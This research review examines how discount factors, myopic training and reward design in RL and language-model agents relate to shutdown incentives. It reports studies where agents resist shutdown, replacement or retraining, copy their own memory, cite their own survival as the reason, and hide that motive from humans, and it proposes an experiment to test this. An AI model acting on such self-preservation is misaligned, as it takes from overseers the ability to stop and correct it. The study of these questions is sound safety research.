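Because of conflation, it matters when γ is changed. The following figures are illustrative, not results from the paper. Suppose the cleaning robot's learned reward combines 95% of its ordinary reward of 1 with 5% of the value of the state it enters. At γ = 0.99, "on" has a value of 100 and "off" has a value of 0. Working now earns a learned reward of 0.95 + 5 = 5.95, and pressing the switch earns 0.95. Both rewards arrive in the current step, so a robot with γ = 0 prefers to work and would give up as much as 5 units of reward to avoid being switched off.

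The table gives the break-even price for avoiding a certain shutdown after the reward function has been fixed.

| γ of the agent | No value in the reward | 5% of value, calculated at γ = 0.9 | 5% of value, calculated at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.95 | 10.95 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 13.55 | 58.55 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 144.05 | 594.05 |

Lowering γ still reduces the value of remaining active, from 594 to 5 in the last column, but it can't remove the part that the robot now receives immediately. Lowering γ to 0.9 before calculating the values would have cut that part to 0.5. Once the value is in the reward, the designer has to correct the reward.

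When the value comes from people's choices, the designer may have no discount factor to lower, because people judge how promising a position is by their own sense of the future, whatever γ the engineers later give the agent.

Potential-based shaping is a standard way to add intermediate rewards safely. It adds reward when value rises and subtracts reward when value falls, so the additions cancel over a whole run. Wu and colleagues trained agents with this type of reward, and the agents agreed with the full planner in 87.9% of the test situations, almost as often as agents with the outcome reward. But the additions cancel only if the agent counts later steps. If the shaping uses γ = 0.99 and the cleaning robot uses γ = 0, the robot's reward is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0 for working and 1 + 0 − 100 = −99 for pressing the switch. The myopic robot then prefers staying on as strongly as an agent with γ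 = 0.99 would have.

### Myopic reasoning

Even if a reward includes no forecasts, it does not determine how a capable agent reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself gives no weight to later steps. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

The essay uses a button that gives an agent 1 now and takes 10 from it in the next episode. A myopic agent should normally press it, but may refrain if it expects its past and future selves to reason exactly as it does. If all of them press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if all refrain, each gets 0. The agent may therefore refrain because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. Philosophers call this superrationality, and it leads a myopic agent to act as if it cared about the future.

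Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. If pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that assigns a probability above 10% to being past that step does better by not pressing it.

In another case, an agent can press "stop", which ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of 1, or "deference", which gives the agent −1 and its predecessor 10. If the agent suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, it may press "deference" and forgo the immediate reward for stopping.

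A myopic agent's behavior also depends on its goal. An agent could care only about the present step and have the goal of not pressing the button. By the same logic, an agent whose only goal is to be running at the next moment would resist shutdown every time. The essay treats goals chosen to do well in training as unlikely in practice, since they seem more complicated than most reasonable training objectives.

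The essay suggests fixing this with a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent always defects against copies of itself and never doubts which moment it is in. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, meets several of these requirements, but an agent that follows it might still turn itself into a different kind of agent to do better. One reader objected that ensuring an agent reasons in this limited way could be about as hard as aligning it.

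A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a tentative answer to part of the problem. According to the comment, policy-gradient training reinforces individual actions and so pushes reward-seeking agents to defect, provided their training includes suitable situations, while selection between whole policies could push them to cooperate. This fits the prisoner's dilemma results of Krueger and colleagues, although their Q-learning runs show that a method without selection can fail too. The comment leaves two problems open: agents that are unsure of their place in time, and agents that change their own reasoning. The experiments by Wu and colleagues don't settle these either, because their agents had no such doubts to reason about.

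### What myopic objectives cost

A myopic agent can miss good strategies as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who thought so would have withheld approval, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned the move. MONA can improve on an expert whose judgement supplies the approval, but only by looking one step beyond that expert's policy. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

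Performance on the intended task falls further when the overseer's foresight is poor. Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in Camera Dropbox with one learned from examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes has little opportunity to misuse them, so the absence of blocking is weak evidence of safety.

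In the tool-calling tasks of Wu and colleagues, an ideal planner's average score fell from 0.77 to 0.72 when it looked only one call ahead. Agents trained with γ = 0 had a similar shortfall on tasks that allowed more calls than they had seen in training. They scored 0.052 below the best possible policy, compared with 0.019 for agents trained with the outcome reward.

The issue arises in language models even before reinforcement learning. They learn to predict text one token, or word fragment, at a time, but ordinary training also adjusts the computation at each token to help with later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares this with myopic training, in which the computation at each token serves only the next prediction. On artificial data, a transformer learned to prepare information for later tokens. On natural language, most of what helped later predictions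 seemed to be information that the model needed for the next token anyway, particularly in smaller models. Preparing information specifically for later tokens became more important as models grew, so myopic training may reduce performance more in large models.

The same work suggests that a myopic language model might be easier to interpret, since all its computation at a given token would go toward predicting the next one. This myopia applies to text prediction, not to reward. A model trained this way could still write out a plan to avoid shutdown, token by token, if its training data contained such plans.

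## Language-model agents: discounting in training and behaviour in shutdown tests

A language-model agent uses software tools to carry out a task. In each turn it writes text, usually including a command, and reads the result. It continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit on turns. Developers often train such agents with a single reward at the end of the task and no discount. Under this training, a longer run doesn't increase the agent's expected reward unless the extra turns improve its chance of success.

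### One reward and no discount

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls this common practice. Every run ends, so the return stays finite without a discount.

Discounting would also be awkward in long runs because the final reward would count for little at the early steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a setup for software tasks in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If each token were a step and γ were 0.9999, the final reward would be worth about two millionths of its full value at the first token. If each turn were a step and γ were 0.95, it would be worth about 4% of its full value at the first turn.

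One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), doesn't estimate the value of states at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, and Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, call it the de facto method. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares the scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

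Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether the attempt took 10 turns or 40. If all eight attempts have the same score, every advantage is 0 and the scores do not change the model.

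Value doesn't accumulate over a longer run here because the agent is rewarded only once. GRPO also has no stored estimate that could build up like the cleaning robot's, but that alone would not prevent accumulation. If the scoring program added 0.1 per turn, a successful attempt of 40 turns would score 5 and one of 10 turns would score 2, so GRPO would favour the longer attempt.

The agent stands to lose its chance of finishing the task. If success earns an undiscounted reward of 1, an agent with an 80% chance of success would lose 0.8 in expected reward if its operators stopped it and scored the unfinished work 0. The loss would be the same with 5 turns left or 50. With discounting, it would be multiplied by γ for each turn remaining.

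Developers who want shorter runs usually change the reward and leave γ at 1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit between training rounds. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows with length. The survey suggests that γ below 1 could serve the same purpose, since it shrinks the final reward more for longer responses, but finds the idea largely unexplored.

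### Learned values and rewards for single turns

Some developers do train a value function, or critic, for example with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *T1* (2026) uses PPO to train an agent for command-line tasks, with a critic as large as the agent. It sets γ = 1 and places the reward for the whole attempt on the last token. The critic is therefore trained to predict the final score from the run so far, and there is no reason for its estimates to grow with the number of turns left.

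The training in *Odysseus* (2026) is closer to the cleaning robot's. The agent plays games of more than 100 turns and receives rewards throughout. A small critic estimates the value of each turn. The agent therefore loses more from being stopped when more reward remains in the game.

Even with γ = 1, the final result may have little influence on how early turns are trained. PPO usually has another setting, λ, which divides the weight between later outcomes and the critic's predictions. With λ = 0.95, an outcome 100 steps away gets a weight of about 0.6%, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains that a fixed λ below 1 makes early steps depend more on these predictions as runs get longer. One remedy is to adjust λ to the length of the run. With a poor critic, an agent could learn to neglect later consequences even without a discount.

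A few methods do use a discount. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives each turn its own reward and discounts the rewards of later turns. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents across several attempts at the same task and discounts the rewards of later attempts. A discount factor of about 0.6 worked best on a puzzle game and an online-shopping task, though the best value varied between environments. Stopping the whole series would deprive an agent trained this way of reward from later attempts as well as the current one.

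Zhong and colleagues add a separate credit for each turn to the GRPO advantage. A judging model rates each turn without seeing later ones. A turn that makes progress can receive 0.5, while one that violates a core requirement receives −0.9 or less. This credit affects only that turn, much like the overseer's approval in MONA, but the final score still affects every turn. The program also subtracts the group's average credit, so extra turns of average quality receive no net credit.

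### How discounting shortened runs

In two experiments, researchers varied γ directly and measured how many turns the agents took. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model learned whether the number was higher or lower. With a smaller γ, it took fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 needed for binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. Finishing sooner doesn't reduce accuracy in this game, because the fastest strategy also reliably finds the number.

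In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, on tasks in which hurrying can cause failure. An example of this kind of task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off all other alarms. In the ProCredit method, a program checks each requirement separately after every turn and rewards the agent with half the change in the fraction of checks passed. Completing the whole task earns a further reward of 1.

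A turn's credit includes its own reward and all later rewards. If an agent reads the list of alarms, changes the time, turns off two other alarms and declares the task complete, the sums of these rewards for its five turns, with γ = 1, are 1.5, 1.5, 1.33, 1.17 and 1. The sum cannot exceed 1.5, however long the run is. Ma and colleagues subtract an average from these sums and add a GRPO-style comparison of whole attempts.

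When γ is below 1, an extra turn that changes nothing reduces the credit of every turn before it by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. Ma and colleagues call this reduction a length tax. At γ = 0.95, it is 5% per extra turn. If we count only the reward for completing the task, the first turn of a successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.38 when the attempt takes 20 turns and 0.23 when it takes 30. At γ = 1, it gets a credit of 1 in both cases.

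To see how the tax worked in practice, Ma and colleagues examined groups of training attempts in which every attempt succeeded. They had produced these attempts with γ = 0.95 and then recalculated the credits with γ = 1. The table gives the share of groups in which the shortest attempt had the highest average credit.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 94.1% | 5.0% |
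| 9 billion | 94.2% | 6.3% |
| 35 billion | 91.9% | 15.5% |

Each group had eight attempts, so choosing one at random would pick the shortest about 12.5% of the time. With γ = 0.95, training favoured the shortest success almost every time.

The trained agents did take fewer turns. The next table shows their results on new tasks, which Ma and colleagues sorted by how often agents trained with ordinary GRPO had solved them.

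| Model and task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

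Discounting halved the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on hard tasks. Ma and colleagues conclude that it removed steps these tasks needed. The model's success rate on easy tasks also fell by nearly 7 points, although they describe success on easy tasks as almost unchanged.

Averaged over three training runs, success across all the tasks in this test set was higher with γ = 1 by about 3 points for the 4-billion model, 10 for the 9-billion model and 13.5 for the largest. The 3-point difference is uncertain, because results for the discounted 4-billion model had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For the 9-billion model, discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded lowered success by 4.5 points instead of 10. Rewarding shorter successes more than longer ones therefore explains only part of the loss.

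Ma and colleagues discounted the credit for individual turns but not the comparison between whole attempts, so discounting both might have a larger effect. The experiment shows that a shorter horizon can lead an agent to finish sooner. It did not test whether the agents would accept an interruption, because nobody asked them to stop before they had finished.

### Credit that extra turns cannot increase

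Designers can avoid rewarding long runs without using a discount. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching for information. After each tool call, an unchanging copy of the original model calculates how likely it would be to produce the correct answer from the information so far. The program converts this into a gap, d, which shrinks as the correct answer becomes more likely. The basic credit for a call is

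credit = log(d before the call / d after the call)

Suppose the first of three calls reduces the gap from 4 to 2, the second leaves it at 2, and the third reduces it to 1. Their credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total is log(4/1), or 1.39, which depends only on the first and last gaps because the intermediate ones cancel (a telescoping sum). Twenty more searches that left the gap unchanged would add nothing, so the agent cannot earn more by padding its attempt.

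The cancellation requires γ = 1. With γ below 1, the credit for a call would be the progress after it, multiplied by γ, minus the progress before it. At γ = 0.95, a useless call would lose the agent credit equal to 5% of its progress so far, which is another penalty on length.

The full TRACE method gives up exact cancellation to account for delayed benefits. A search may help only when the agent opens one of the pages it found, so each call also receives some credit for progress over the next few calls. A useless call just before a useful one can therefore receive credit. The last calls also receive a share of the credit for the final result. Agents still learned to search well without being rewarded for length. One 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches.

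### Decisions about the agent itself

The training methods suggest what an agent might lose by stopping, but researchers have to test finished models to find out how they respond. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from six developers in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent works for a person or organisation and has simulated tools. It discovers that the outcome its employer needs would involve shutting down, replacing, restricting or retraining it. A simulated human then leaves the decision to the agent.

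Zhang and colleagues count any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse this outcome as self-preservation, whatever the reason. A language model judged the agent's behaviour, and a program checked the tool-call log to see whether the outcome happened. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the outcome the employer needed did not happen.

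Agents gave their own fate as the main reason in 37% of the self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Zhang and colleagues also compared closely matched scenarios, changing one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, self-preservation blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. Self-preservation cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. When someone else could reliably do the agent's work, cases citing the task roughly halved and those citing the agent's own fate stayed the same.

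The agents therefore seem to respond to at least two different losses. A reward for completing the current task could help explain why an agent resists leaving it unfinished, but it gives no direct reason to avoid deletion once the task is over. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if an agent is only playing a character with a survival instinct, it can still cause harm when it acts through tools.

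Concern for other people can also increase self-preservation. In one scenario, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent could have protected the clinic by telling the human about the notes, so Zhang and colleagues counted keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation. In another comparison, agents protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

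An agent's stated reason may not be its actual one. Zhang and colleagues had access to gpt-oss-120b's private reasoning for 79 self-preservation episodes. In 35 of them, the reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the model told the human so in only 17 of those. Other cases, such as ending a conversation too early, may reflect limited ability. The base scenarios also combine eight pressures towards self-preservation, so the overall rate doesn't indicate how often self-preservation happens in ordinary use.

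### Requests to stop unfinished work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested simpler requests. They inserted an instruction to stop into records of unfinished software work and observed how seven models continued. The agents could check whether the instruction came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models did not comply in 0.8% of code repairs, 3.6% of command-line tasks and 1.4% of recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three kinds of work.

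The main objection to shutdown tests is that an agent may keep working because its instructions are unclear or the request does not seem genuine. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that examines unclear instructions as a cause. They also cite experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) in which stronger instructions to allow shutdown reduced interference by most models but did not eliminate it.

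Biyani and colleagues found evidence for this objection. In separate tests where agents had no way to verify the request, non-compliance mostly rose. On command-line tasks it rose from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, though it fell slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ignoring an unverified request can be the right response, because an outsider can easily disrupt a model that stops for everyone. When they placed unauthorised requests in files that agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none.

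Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not comply, so doubts about the source don't explain every case. These cases make up 60.8% of the non-compliance in the developer sessions. As a share of all tests, they make up about 0.9% in developer sessions, 0.2% in code repairs and 0.4% in command-line tasks. Some agents seem to have misunderstood their options. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

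If agents resist because they have a stake in finishing, they might resist more as success gets closer. On code repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end. On command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer agents questioned whether the request was genuine. It hardly changed over the developer sessions. This is a rough test, since the position in a recording doesn't show how much work remains.

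The ShutdownMod rates are much lower than those in SURVIVAL, which counts even a protest followed by compliance as self-preservation. ShutdownMod also tests only how an agent responds to a shutdown request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

### An experiment to connect training and shutdown

Neither SURVAIVAL nor ShutdownMod varies γ, and the models differ in many aspects of their training, so these tests cannot isolate the effect of the training horizon. If nearly all developers use γ = 1, the discount factor is unlikely to explain why self-preservation ranges from 4% to 64%, though it could still affect every model. The amount of training may matter too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed stronger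 preferences for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

Ma and colleagues varied γ but did not test shutdown. An experimenter could test whether γ affects shutdown behaviour by training copies of one model on the same tasks with the same method, changing only γ, and then asking each copy to stop. Qwen3.5-9B would be a practical choice because Ma and colleagues have already trained it at both discount factors, and it had the third-highest rate of self-preservation in SURVAIVAL.

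The experiment should include some agents trained on single tasks and others trained on long sequences of tasks, with credit carried from one task to the next. Suppose each completed task earns a reward of 1 and success is certain. The table gives the discounted reward an agent would lose if it were stopped now.

| γ per turn | One task, 1 turn left | One task, 10 turns left | One task, 30 turns left | Start of 100 ten-turn tasks |
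|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The discount factor makes little difference just before the end of a single task, so a test given only at that point could miss most of its effect.

The agents should be able to verify the request to stop, and the experimenter should know roughly how many turns remain. To measure the break-even point, the experimenter could give each agent an approved way to continue that lowers its score by a stated amount, and increase that amount until the agent accepts shutdown. Cullen and colleagues' results with DReST suggest this is feasible, since changing the fine-tuning reward altered what language models would give up to influence shutdown.

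Discounted agents may complete fewer tasks, which would itself reduce what they lose by stopping. The experimenter should therefore compare the copies on tasks they complete equally often. The experimenter should also train another group of copies with γ = 1 and a penalty for unusually long runs. If these agents accept early shutdown as readily as the discounted ones, a general habit of keeping runs short could explain the result.

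If non-compliance is as rare as in ShutdownMod, the experiment will need many tests. Detecting a difference between non-compliance rates of 1% and 2% with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level, takes about 2,300 independent tests of each copy. Each discount factor also needs several training runs, because Ma and colleagues' results varied considerably between runs.

A more sensitive measure could reduce the number of tests needed. Davaripour compares the probabilities a model assigns to keeping a process running and to stopping it, which can reveal a shift even when the final answer stays the same. Experimenters would still need to observe actions, since agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of the self-preservation episodes that Zhang and colleagues recorded.
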